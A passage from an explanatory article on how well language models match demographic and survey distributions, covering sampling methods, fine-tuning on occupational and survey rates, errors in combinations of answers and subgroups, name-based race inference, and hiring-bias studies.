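Qwen3-32B came fairly close to the target for race but far exceeded the target share of women, so a model can follow one stated distribution and miss another in the same prompt.

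When each person is described in a separate request, the model has no record of the people it has already described. It can match the target only by giving each option the right probability every time, which instruction-tuned models rarely do. Raising the temperature doesn't help enough. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's preferred answer was sometimes so much more probable than the alternative that a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the maximum setting is 2.

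Newer models have done somewhat better at simple draws, but not reliably. Jang and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, five distributions each to sample from. The total variation distance from the target was above 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases, although Gemini 3 Flash came within 0.06 for a fair coin. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), Gu, De and colleagues told Gemini 3.5 Flash to inspect four servers equally often, and it chose one only about once in a thousand calls. These tests used numbers and arbitrary labels rather than demographic rates, and companies have released stronger models since. A user of a current model should therefore test it with a few hundred requests before relying on a stated rate.

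### Asking for many people at once

Models do much better when they produce a whole set of people in one response, because each new entry can depend on the earlier ones. When Jang and colleagues asked the same five models for lists of 20 draws, the distance was at most 0.05 in all 25 cases. When they varied the list length with GPT-4o, a list of one was as inaccurate as an ordinary request, but with 20 entries the distance was at most 0.08 on all four targets.

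A user who wants 20 stories about nurses could therefore ask for a list of 20 characters first, then request a story about each. GPT-4o gave the entries in such lists in nearly the same order every time, so it seems to arrange them rather than draw them at random. The order does not matter if the user needs the whole set, but the first entry alone would be predictable. *Failure to Mix* (2025) warns that asking for many answers and keeping only the last, or one chosen at random, may not produce the desired probabilities either.

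Very long lists are less reliable. Zhao and colleagues asked 11 models for 1,000 numbers at a time from each of 15 distributions. The best model passed a statistical test for six of the distributions, and the typical model passed for one. Gu and colleagues found that one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's long lists repeated itself every ten values.

Some survey simulations need a separate answer from each simulated person, so a single list or description of the population's answers isn't enough. For these, Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the answer options and the wording of the question, which reduced GPT-4o's distance from the real Pew results from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, so the variation added more than noise. The varied prompts were still much less accurate than a single description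 of the whole population's answers (0.22).

### Drawing the attribute outside the model

Ordinary software can make the draw correctly. It generates a random number between 0 and 1, then prompts the model for a story about a woman if the number is below 0.88 and about a man otherwise. For a fixed set of 100 stories, it can request 88 about women and 12 about men, which also removes the sampling error. The model then only has to follow an instruction about one character. OLMo 3 7B appeared to do this in about 90% of the stories for which Gadhia and colleagues stated a gender.

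A model that can run code can make the random draw itself, but Gu and colleagues found that separate requests to Gemini models gave the same results. Random-number generators start from a value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. The models wrote code that didn't set a seed, and the system that ran the code appeared to start from the same one every time. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed solved this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction. Requests made at nearly the same moment could still produce similar numbers.

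A more robust method is to put a random number in the prompt and have the model convert it into a choice. Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could do this for ten equally likely digits, and a larger one could do it for four directions with unequal probabilities. Asking a model to invent its own random text is less reliable. According to *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B kept producing strings that began with the same characters. Having the model write two strings and compare them character by character improved the results, including for prompts with set attributes, but generating a random number with ordinary software is simpler.

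A model with web access could also look up the target rate, but it might find the rate for registered nurses in one request and for all nurses in the next, so having the user check the figure once and keep it fixed is safer. Drawing several traits separately also loses the links between them, such as the one between age and religion. The provider of a chatbot also has to decide which requests need a draw at all. Google got this wrong when Gemini varied the race of America's Founding Fathers.

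### Training on occupational rates

Training can build the rates into the model, so that users don't have to supply them, and it might extend to occupations with no published rate. The standard method already has the right goal. Suppose 88 of 100 training examples describe a nurse as a woman and 12 as a man, and let q be the probability that the model gives to "woman". Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy,

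−[0.88 ln q + 0.12 ln(1 − q)],

which is lowest at q = 0.88. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence from the target plus a constant, so training directly on KL divergence has the same optimum. The direct method uses the exact target at every step instead of relying on a correctly mixed set of examples. If outcomes take several tokens to write, *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) arranges them in a tree and trains the next-token probabilities at each branch.

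Shrestha and Srinivasan trained two Llama models to reduce the KL divergence between the gender splits in their template sentences and the splits in US labour statistics. They divided the occupations into mostly male, mostly female and balanced groups. To stop the group with the largest errors from dominating, they divided each group's loss by a running average of that group's own losses. They also gave less weight to groups whose losses fluctuated more. They then measured the divergence on occupations and sentences that they had kept out of training:

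| Occupations | Llama 3.2 3B, before | After | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 0.199 | 0.089 | 0.181 | 0.069 |
| Mostly female | 0.108 | 0.051 | 0.114 | 0.057 |
| Balanced | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| All | 0.123 | 0.057 | 0.118 | 0.051 |

The divergence fell by 50% to 62% for the mostly male and mostly female occupations. It roughly tripled for the balanced ones, but only from the equivalent of a 53–47 split to about 56–44. Perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text, rose by 1% to 6%.

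The group weighting probably contributed little to the overall gain. Shrestha and Srinivasan trained three older BERT-type models with and without it, and the overall reductions in divergence differed by at most three percentage points. The weighting mainly changed which occupations improved. In the smallest model, it raised the reduction for mostly female occupations from 43% to 57% and slightly lowered the reduction for mostly male occupations.

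A bigger concern is whether the two Llama models would write about men and women at the right rates. The template measure seems to average the loss over tokens. If it does, it greatly understates a model's skew, and training on it could make the model overshoot. For an occupation that is 10% female and a sentence of eight tokens, a remaining divergence of 0.069 corresponds to a measured split of about 68% male to 32% female. With averaged losses, the male version of the whole sentence would then be about 400 times as probable as the female one, when the right ratio is 9. Counting the male and female characters in stories generated before and after training would show whether the models have this problem.

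### Steering tokens

Jiang and colleagues split the problem into choosing an attribute and writing text that fits it. They assign a steering token to each attribute, such as "0" for male and "1" for female. One part of the training uses KL divergence to bring the probabilities of these tokens to the target rates for each occupation. The other part uses Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains on individual responses labelled desirable or undesirable, to teach the model to write text that matches the token before it. To generate a response, the software draws a steering token according to the trained probabilities, adds it to the prompt and lets the model continue.

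The table shows the average error for gender across the four models. An error of 0.10 means that the share of women in an occupation was off by 10 percentage points on average. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse responses.

| Method | UK, actual rates | UK, equal split | US, actual rates | US, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.196 | 0.306 | 0.181 | 0.308 |
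| Rates in the prompt | 0.237 | 0.307 | 0.230 | 0.301 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.129 | 0.070 | 0.196 | 0.067 |
| DPO | 0.183 | 0.500 | 0.186 | 0.500 |
| Steering tokens | 0.098 | 0.068 | 0.105 | 0.070 |

Ordinary fine-tuning did as well as steering tokens for an equal split, which requires only one rate for all occupations. Steering tokens were clearly better at matching actual rates, which are different for each occupation. Some of the equal-split results could hardly improve. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's error of 0.046 on the UK occupations is close to the 0.04 that sampling noise alone would produce.

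Training Qwen2.5-1.5B on actual rates with steering tokens barely changed its error on US occupations, which went from 0.159 to 0.158, although its error for an equal split fell from 0.300 to 0.054. Using "he" and "she" as the steering tokens instead of digits lowered the error on US occupations only to 0.136. It is unclear why the model improved so little. There were only 14 US occupations to learn from, but the other three models improved on the same ones.

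The training carried over to other occupations. Jiang and colleagues trained the models on one country's occupations and tested them on the other's, and the errors for actual rates were between 0.078 and 0.095. They describe the test occupations as American in the text but as British in the table's caption. The two lists differ considerably, so the models probably did more than memorise rates.

The improvement did not carry over to gender in stories. When the models wrote about a day in a worker's life, steering tokens changed the error for gender by between −0.03 and +0.06, and the error stayed between 0.22 and 0.37 in most tests. The same method reduced the error for the mood of the stories by 0.10 to 0.17. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's associations between gender and occupation are harder to override in longer text. Another possibility is that the steering tokens had the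 right probabilities but the stories did not match them. The researchers checked whether the text matched the token only for short answers.

Anyone who knows the target rate could skip the KL training and have software pick the steering token at random, with probabilities that match that rate. The trained probabilities are useful only when the rate is unknown or too inconvenient to supply.

### Why standard preference training fails

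For an actual rate of 88% women, the DPO training data contain 88 pairs that prefer "woman" to "man" and 12 that prefer the reverse. If p is the share of pairs that prefer "woman", the DPO loss is lowest when

new log-odds = old log-odds + (1/β) ln(p/(1 − p)),

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. At β = 0.1, a common value, a 60% majority adds about 4 to the log-odds, which turns an even split into 98–2. DPO treats the share of pairs as evidence about which answer is better, not as the rate at which to give it. Women make up 21% of US software developers, but Jiang and colleagues found that a model trained with DPO never made one a woman.

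With an equal target, the formula adds nothing, so the model should not change. But DPO's error was exactly 0.500 for every model, which means each occupation ended up with only one gender. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to preference training's tendency to settle on a single best response. The formula doesn't predict that for evenly divided pairs, so unstable training may be the more likely cause. Replacing KTO with DPO in their own method also produced errors of 0.50 in some tests.

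Arabi and colleagues solved a related problem in reinforcement learning. In a popular version of the method, the model answers the same prompt many times, and training reinforces the answers whose rewards are above the average for that prompt. If the reward measures how well the answers as a whole match the target, every answer gets the same reward, so subtracting the average leaves zero and the model learns nothing.

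Their solution is to give each answer a reward of

2 × (target rate of that answer − its share among the other answers).

Suppose the target is 88% women and the model answers "woman" 60 times and "man" 4 times. Each "woman" answer gets a reward of 2 × (0.88 − 59/63), or about −0.11, and each "man" answer gets 2 × (0.12 − 3/63), or about 0.14. Training therefore makes "man" more likely. The size of the reward also matters. Arabi and colleagues calculate that if the reward depended only on whether an answer was too common or too rare, the rate of an outcome with a target of 0.1% would drift towards about 1%, which would be a serious error for a small minority.

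Researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to sample from distributions stated in the prompt, including colours in an urn and countries' answers to opinion questions. They then tested it on a new task, sampling the book preferences of demographic groups. Training removed 61% to 72% of the error on this task, after allowing for sampling noise. When the prompt left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them from context, such as the respondent's country, training still removed 56% to 69%. The improvement was smaller, 36%, for unfamiliar kinds of mathematical distribution.

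Unlike a model trained on fixed rates, this one can follow a new target without retraining. But the method only works if the model sometimes gives the rarer answer. If all 64 answers to a prompt are "woman", they all get the same reward and the signal disappears again. For a model that gives "woman" a probability of 0.99, this would happen in about half of the sets of 64 answers.

Training can also damage other abilities. In the tests on opinions and urns, the trained model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell by 2.1 points. When Arabi and colleagues instead used ordinary cross-entropy training on mathematical distributions, the MMLU score fell by 10 points and the score on an instruction-following test fell by 23. Jiang and colleagues report negligible losses from their methods, but their MMLU results are hard to interpret because they measured only 29% for Qwen2.5-1.5B before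 training, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Arabi and colleagues measured 58% for the same model. On the other three tests Jiang and colleagues used, no score fell by more than 2.4 points with steering tokens.

### Training on survey results

The same idea applies to surveys, where the target is the published share of respondents who gave each answer. If the prompt describes only the group, training on the group's shares is equivalent to training on each member's answer separately, so published results can replace individual records.

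Imam cites two earlier projects of this kind, both from 2025. Suh and colleagues trained models on the answer distributions of US subpopulations, and Cao and colleagues trained the probabilities of the first answer token for populations around the world. Imam's own model learns how each group differs from a starting distribution, called the reference.

Imam compared it with three simple methods. Suppose 60% of a country agrees with a statement, 25% is neutral and 15% disagrees.

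| Method | How it works | Example for older people |
|---|---|---|
| National result | Gives every group the national shares | 60, 25, 15 |
| Carry-forward | Adds the group's last published gap from the national result, here +6, −4 and −2 | 66, 21, 13 |
| Typical gap | Adds the group's average gap on earlier questions with the same answer format, here +2, +1 and −3 | 62, 26, 12 |

The typical-gap method does not use the content of the question, so it can capture only general habits, such as a group's tendency to choose "agree". It sets any negative share to zero and rescales the rest. For groups with little data, it pulls the gap towards the average across countries.

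The next table gives the average total variation distance from the published results. The first set contains 278 questions whose wording did not appear in training, although nearly all came from familiar surveys. In the second set, 85% of the results were for questions that had also appeared in earlier rounds of a survey.

| Method | Held-out questions | Mostly repeated questions |
|---|---|---|
| National result | 0.0556 | 0.0506 |
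| Carry-forward | 0.0554 | 0.0405 |
| Typical gap | 0.0509 | 0.0496 |
| Imam's model | 0.0449 | 0.0458 |

On held-out questions, the trained model's error was 12% lower than that of the typical-gap method, an absolute difference of six answers in a thousand. An earlier version, trained in the same way on less data, did not beat the typical-gap method. Some of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the surveys, which no model can remove. With five equally popular answers and 500 respondents in a group, chance alone would put the published result an average of 0.036 from the truth.

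General-purpose models were more accurate than Imam's model on new questions. Given the same national results, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 had errors of 0.037 and 0.033 on a sample of 1,000 group results, compared with 0.047 for Imam's model. On the mostly repeated questions, carry-forward was much more accurate than Imam's model, and the Claude models were slightly more accurate than carry-forward. Imam's model did match the Claude models on opinion surveys from the families it was trained on. It correctly predicted the direction of a group's difference from the national result 84% of the time, compared with 77% for the typical-gap method.

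Unfamiliar surveys are riskier. On a transit operator's survey, an earlier model's adjustments raised the error from 0.051 to 0.062. Imam added a rule that uses known results from part of a survey to decide when to trust the model, and here it nearly always returned the reference instead. This prevented the increase in error, but the rule requires some results from the new survey.

Imam founded Bineric AI, which is developing a commercial simulation product based on the model. The company has not released the model or its training data, and the paper doesn't name the training surveys, so outsiders can't reproduce the results exactly. Most of the held-out surveys also took place before the release of the open model that Imam started from, so that model's training data may include some of their results.

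### Correcting the predicted distribution

A user can also correct a model's survey predictions without training the model. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, fitted a regression to estimate the actual share for each answer from the share a model predicted. They applied the regression to the model's predictions for new questions and rescaled the results to add up to 1. They tested 15 models on three surveys, using a score that is 100% for a perfect match and falls the further the predicted answers would have to move along the answer scale to match the actual ones.

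The correction improved the score in 94.8% of combinations of survey, model and method, by an average of 16.3%. Across the best model from each of five families, the score rose from 64.0% to 84.7% when the researchers counted repeated answers, and from 81.1% to 86.2% when they asked the model to write out a distribution. One to ten known distributions could be enough for the correction. But it made predictions worse for some demographic groups, so users interested in a particular group should check that group separately.

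Much of the gain may have little to do with knowledge of the group. With written distributions, prompts that didn't mention the group reached 85.1% after correction, about one point less than prompts that did. On one of the surveys, the World Values Survey, nine of 15 corrected scores for prompts without a group were exactly 80.3%, although they came from different models and methods. The most likely explanation is that the regression gave every answer the same share regardless of the model's predictions. Comparing the corrected predictions with an equal split across the answers would show how much the model contributes.

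### When a published table is the better tool

If an agency has published the rate for the right group and question, there is no benefit in having a model predict it. Steering tokens left an average error of about 10 percentage points on actual gender rates, even though the training data contained those rates. A table of published rates is also easier to keep current, because updating a rate means changing one number instead of training the model again.

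If the latest figure is missing but an earlier survey asked the same question, carrying the group's last gap forward gives a good first estimate. For a new question, the typical-gap method is the baseline a model has to beat. Imam's results suggest trying a strong general-purpose model with the national result in the prompt before training a specialized one. The user can test either model on questions whose results are public but too recent for the model to have seen.

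Training makes more sense for an organisation that can't send its data to an outside provider, since Imam's model runs on a single graphics processor with 32 GB of memory. It may also help when many occupations or groups have no published rates, as long as similar ones that do are available for training and testing. For fiction, a random draw from a table already gives the right mix of characters, so training is worth paying for only if it makes the model follow the attribute it is given.

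## What a match on group rates does not show

Drawing answers at random from a published table gives every group the right rate, and a well-trained model might come close. The simulated people can still give unrealistic combinations of answers, and errors for smaller groups within a group can cancel out. Accurate probabilities can also mislead when someone uses them to estimate something other than what they describe, and accurate group rates can mislead when someone uses them to judge an individual.

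### Right answers in the wrong combinations

Suppose a bank wants to know how many people have both credit-card debt and a car loan. In the population, 50% have card debt and 40% have a car loan, and a set of simulated people matches both rates exactly:

| | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Both debts | 30% | 20% |
| Card debt only | 20% | 30% |
| Car loan only | 10% | 20% |
| Neither | 40% | 30% |

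The total variation distance is 0 for each question on its own but 0.20 for the combinations of answers. The two debts have a correlation of 0.41 in the population and 0 in the simulation, as happens when software draws each answer separately. The bank would underestimate the number of people with both debts by a third. It couldn't detect this error from the two published rates, because at those rates anywhere from 0% to 40% of people could have both debts.

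In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that matches a group's answers to single questions also reproduces the relations between those answers. They compared two ways of making Phi-3-mini, a small open model, answer like members of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. The first, persona prompting, tells the model to answer as a member of the group. The second, OpinionGPT, is a set of versions of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned on posts from Reddit forums for each group. Each version answered 193 questions from the World Values Survey 500 times.

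Fine-tuning came closer to the survey's answer distributions for eight of the ten groups. Persona prompting made the answers too uniform. When the model answered as a liberal, for example, it gave the same response all 500 times on 17 of the questions.

To study relations between answers, the researchers calculated each group's average answer to each question, leaving out 18 questions whose options have no natural order. They then computed the correlation between every pair of questions across the ten groups and compared these correlations with the real ones:

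| | Match with the real pattern (1 is perfect) | Typical error in a correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Persona prompting | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Real averages, shuffled among groups | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Two halves of the real respondents | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Neither method did much better than shuffling. Persona prompting did worse than fine-tuning on single questions but reproduced the pattern of correlations slightly better, although its typical error was larger. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 topics, the match rose to 0.24 for persona prompting and fell to −0.02 for fine-tuning. Larger models may do better, but these results show that a method can predict single answers more accurately without better reproducing the relations between them.

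### From groups to individuals

The correlations in that study are between group averages, and these can differ from the relations among individuals. Here is an invented example with two towns:

| | Older residents' share of the town | Support among older residents | Support among younger residents | Support in the whole town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 20% | 30% | 42.5% | 40% |
| Town B | 60% | 50% | 75% | 60% |

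The town with more older residents supports the policy more, but in both towns older people support it less than younger people do. Someone with only the first and last columns might conclude that older people support it more. Statisticians call the attempt to learn about individuals from such totals ecological inference. Many different sets of individuals produce the same totals, so any conclusion depends on an added assumption, for example that older people hold the same views in both towns.

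A model could reproduce every correlation between group averages and still generate individuals with implausible combinations of answers. Testing for this requires records that link several answers from the same person.

In *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer option, using linked answers to 20 two-option questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. Telling Jev a respondent's real answer to one question improved its predictions of other answers in several comparisons, but the predicted links between answers could still be too strong or too weak. To simulate a complete respondent, a model has to use answers it generated itself. In three tests with three questions each, letting Jev use its generated second answer to predict the third made the combinations of answers less accurate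 in one test and hardly changed them in the other two.

They also describe a check that needs no linked human answers. Suppose a model predicts that 50% of people have card debt and that 60% of those people have a car loan, so 30% have both. Asked in the other order, it predicts that 40% have a car loan and that half of those people have card debt, so 20% have both. At least one of the two figures for people who have both must be wrong by 5 points or more. In general, if two question orders give distributions that are a distance D apart, at least one of the distributions is D/2 or more from the truth. Jev's answers depended on the order in both cases Wu and Xiao tested. Passing the check would not prove that a model is right, since both orders can share an error.

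Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) ran a larger test in *Plausible but Not Valid*. They gave 37 language models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had the models fill in a 68-question survey about work. They scored the results from 0 to 1 on six properties, including the correlations between questions. The best model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method that copies each question's distribution and the correlations between questions, scored 0.82 using only other employees' answers. The profiled employees' real answers scored 0.89.

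The models usually got the direction of a relation right but made people too consistent, which can lead a researcher to false conclusions. The original survey was designed to test whether employees' attitudes to change affect their performance through their engagement at work. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested seven such indirect effects, four were significant for the simulated employees but not for the real ones. A statistical model trained on simulated employees also predicted real employees' outcomes worse than guessing the average.

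*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a similar finding from another study, that simulated philosophers' views were too strongly correlated across questions. It also cites evidence that language models predict the association between two attitudes fairly well for the population as a whole. This contrast resembles the gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it, and suggests that the errors don't always come from a lack of knowledge.

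One remedy is to adjust whole questionnaires instead of single answers. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) uses one model to estimate the answer rates for each question and another to generate completed questionnaires. Software then selects some questionnaires more often than others until their answer rates match the estimates. If too few simulated people have card debt, for instance, it selects the questionnaires of those who do more often, keeping all their other answers. This improved accuracy on combinations of answers while keeping single-question accuracy competitive. However, the method can only preserve the relations between answers that the second model has learned, and matching the rates won't correct them if they are wrong.

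### Errors that cancel out

A model can match several broad groups and be wrong about everyone in them. Suppose four equally large groups answer a yes-or-no question, and compare the actual share who say yes with a model's prediction:

| | Degree | No degree | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Actual 70%, predicted 50% | Actual 30%, predicted 50% | Actual 50%, predicted 50% |
| Younger | Actual 40%, predicted 60% | Actual 60%, predicted 40% | Actual 50%, predicted 50% |
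| Both | Actual 55%, predicted 55% | Actual 45%, predicted 45% | Actual 50%, predicted 50% |

The model's rates are exactly right by age, by education and overall, but off by 20 points in each of the four combinations of age and education. A campaign that used the model to find its supporters would miss the strongest group, older people with degrees. As with the scores corrected separately by age and sex, the errors would show up only in rates for the combinations.

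Wu and Xiao found an example of this in Jev's predictions for a 2017 survey. Among all respondents, 63% said that men and women have similar workplace abilities, and Jev predicted 61%. Among women who described themselves as having traditional values, the actual share was 62%, but Jev predicted 20%. For men with traditional values, the figures were 56% and 16%. Jev appears to have relied on a stereotype of traditional people that the survey contradicts, and this was not visible in its prediction for the whole population.

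The errors can also concern which groups differ from each other. In the next example, groups A, B and C are equally large, and three models all predict the right overall rate of 50%:

| | A | B | C | Average error | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 40% | 50% | 60% | | |
| Model 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.7 points | None |
| Model 2 | 30% | 50% | 70% | 6.7 points | Twice as large as they should be |
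| Model 3 | 40% | 60% | 50% | 6.7 points | Right size on the whole, wrong groups |

This example is simplified from *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026), which proposes three scores to tell such models apart. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between a group's real and predicted answers. Adaptability compares the typical distance between two groups in the model's answers with the typical distance in the survey. Structure is the rank correlation between the model's between-group distances and the survey's, so it is high when the pairs of groups that differ most in the survey also differ most in the model. A negative correlation counts as 0.

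They applied the scores to questions about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust from the World Values Survey. They divided respondents from five countries into up to 687 small groups by characteristics such as country, sex, age and education. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and six open models. They tested each open model as released and in versions fine-tuned towards German or Mexican answers. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and method of getting the answer, the median accuracy was 0.83, but the median structure score was 0.06. Structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 of the combinations.

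A baseline that gives every group the survey's overall distribution, as Model 1 does, scored between 0.85 and 0.92 and did at least as well as the language models in 157 of the 164 combinations. The accuracy figure is therefore less impressive than it looks. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment on buying instant noodles in Korea. No model predicted the distribution of quantities bought better than a baseline that ignored the experimental conditions, even though some models matched the human averages well.

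Making a model's groups differ more doesn't solve the problem. Models in their released form exaggerated the differences between groups in nine combinations, but the structure correlation was above 0.1 in only one of these. Fine-tuning towards Mexican answers moved the models' average closer to Mexico's but didn't make the differences between groups within Mexico more accurate.

Sampling error lowers the structure score somewhat. The happiness question had about 27,000 respondents in 687 groups, an average of about 39 per group, so even a perfect model would score below 1. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a median near zero. Comparing two random halves of the respondents would show how high a model could realistically score.

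### When calibration makes a later estimate worse

Researchers who have no record of people's race often infer it from names and then compare the inferred groups. *Who Gets Counted?* tests this practice on 19,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their race when they registered. In this sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. White voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters.

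The simplest way to use race probabilities is as weights, so someone with a 0.8 chance of being Black counts as 0.8 of a Black voter and 0.2 of a White one. This understates gaps even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Suppose 100 voters each have a 0.8 chance of being Black, another 100 each have a 0.2 chance, and everyone who isn't Black is White. If 73% of Black voters and 20% of White voters are Democrats regardless of their names, about 62% of the first hundred and 31% of the second will be Democrats. The weighted rate is 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 31% = 56% for Black voters and 37% for White voters. The estimated gap is 19 points instead of 53 because each weighted group includes many members of the other. With the real voters, weighting understated the registration gap by 58% to 81%.

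A method called BIRDiE reduces this error by estimating race and the outcome together, so that a voter's party registration also helps to indicate their race. With race probabilities from BISG, the standard method based on surnames and addresses, BIRDiE came close to both true gaps. The researchers then calibrated the BISG probabilities with a regression, fitting it on half of the voters and applying it to the other half. In further versions, the regression also used a language model's guess about each voter's race. Here are BIRDiE's estimates from each set of probabilities:

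| Race probabilities | Most likely race is correct | Registration gap (true: 52.9 points) | Age gap (true: 4.3 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BISG | 74.1% | 54.9 | 3.8 |
| Calibrated BISG | 77.4% | 63.2 | 8.1 |
| Calibrated, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 59.5 | 10.6 |
| Calibrated, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.4% | 59.1 | 9.3 |
| Calibrated, with Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.9% | 60.7 | 8.9 |

Every calibrated version predicted individuals' race better than the original BISG but gave worse estimates of both gaps. The paper doesn't isolate the cause. BIRDiE assumes that among people of the same race in the same place, names are unrelated to the outcome. The language models used first names, which might violate this assumption for age because they go in and out of fashion. But calibration increased the bias even without a language model, so this can't be the whole explanation. Errors in the original probabilities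 may also have offset errors elsewhere in the method by chance.

The calibration test shows that better predictions of race don't guarantee a better estimate of a racial gap. It was exploratory and used one sample from one state, so it doesn't establish that calibration usually harms such estimates. The earlier results in which multicalibration reduced bias were about a single overall rate, not a gap between groups whose membership also had to be inferred.

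Missing answers can distort estimates even more. Claude Haiku gave no usable label for about half of the voters. It was right about 89.3% of those it did label, the highest share of any tool, but its labels put the age gap at 10.3 years, 6.0 years more than the true gap. Of that excess, 4.4 years came from which voters it labeled, mainly because the Black voters for whom it answered "Unknown" were older than average. Using another tool's labels for the unlabeled voters brought the estimated age gap to within about 0.1 years of the true one but made the estimate of the registration gap less accurate. A researcher therefore has to test each estimate separately, on people whose race is on record.

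### True rates and individual people

A lender or employer might treat an accurate group rate as a reason to prefer one person to another. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) studied how group membership affects language models' choices between job candidates. They tested 29 models on 177 US occupations, with 70,800 pairs of invented candidates per model. They made eight copies of each résumé that differed only in the stated gender, race and disability status, then paired copies of different résumés and asked the model to pick one candidate. They used regression to separate the effect of group membership from that of qualifications.

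Among the 20 instruction-tuned models, the odds of selection were 13% higher for women than for equally qualified men, 8% higher for Black candidates than for White ones, and 6% lower for disabled candidates than for others. At odds 13% higher, a model choosing between a man and a woman with equal qualifications picks the woman about 53% of the time. In ten matched comparisons, instruction tuning made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and the disadvantage for disabled candidates two and a half times as large.

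Some of the résumés listed no work experience, which also hid the candidate's general skills. On these résumés, the disadvantage for disabled candidates grew from 7% lower odds to 11%, and the advantage for women shrank from 15% to 10%. The advantage for Black candidates also shrank, but the change could be due to chance. This pattern resembles what economists call statistical discrimination, in which an employer who lacks information about a person relies on beliefs about the person's group.

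Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models' generalizations about groups are accurate, so the study is not evidence that models misapply true rates. But group membership carried no information in the experiment, because every group had the same résumés. A model that lowered its estimate of a disabled candidate's hidden skills was wrong about these candidates, whatever is true of the labour market.

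Suppose, however, that the rates are right for the applicants. An employer knows that 80% of applicants from group A and 75% from group B would stay for two years, and has to choose between two applicants, one from each group, whose résumés are otherwise equal. The argument for using the rates is that they are evidence like any other. Ignoring them makes the predictions less accurate and, as in Hedden's example of the unlabelled coins, can make them miscalibrated within groups.

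One argument against using group rates is that a small difference in rates can lead to a large difference in treatment. If the employer always picks the candidate with the higher estimate, group A wins every tie. Three-quarters of the applicants from group B would have stayed, but they lose the job because of what others in their group do. The rates may also reflect past discrimination, for instance if members of group B left because their managers treated them badly. And an employer who never hires from group B will not collect the evidence that could correct an outdated rate. There is also the reference class problem, since each candidate belongs to other groups whose rates might favour the candidate from group B.

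Better information about individuals makes the dispute less important but doesn't end it. Suppose 75% of the people who would stay pass a work test, compared with 25% of those who would leave. An applicant from group B who passes has a 90% chance of staying, while one from group A who fails has a 57% chance. The test result outweighs the group rates, which affect the ranking only of candidates with the same result. An employer who could cheaply use such a test has a weak defence for relying on group rates instead.

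Using a group rate can be illegal even when the rate is accurate. In 1978, in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart*, the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not make women pay more than men into a pension plan, even though women live longer on average. A test of a model's accuracy can show whether a group rate is true, but not whether it is acceptable to apply that rate to a person.

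### Checks for a claimed match

Someone judging a claim that a model matches the facts about groups could proceed in this order, stopping when the remaining checks don't apply to the planned use:

1. Find out which groups, outcomes and target rates the claim covers. Compare the model's error with that of a baseline that gives every group the overall rate.
2. Break the results down by combinations of traits, as far as sample sizes allow, and report whether each error is too high or too low.
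3. Compare the differences between groups with the real ones, checking both their size and which groups differ.
4. If the use depends on several answers from the same person, compare the combinations with linked individual records. If there are no such records, ask the questions in different orders and see whether the combinations change.
5. If the outputs will feed into another estimate, calculate that estimate for people whose true values are on record. Include the cases that the model left blank.
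6. If the model will affect decisions about individuals, change only the stated group in otherwise identical cases and measure how often the decision changes. Then decide whether the law and the purpose of the decision permit that effect, even if the underlying rates are correct.
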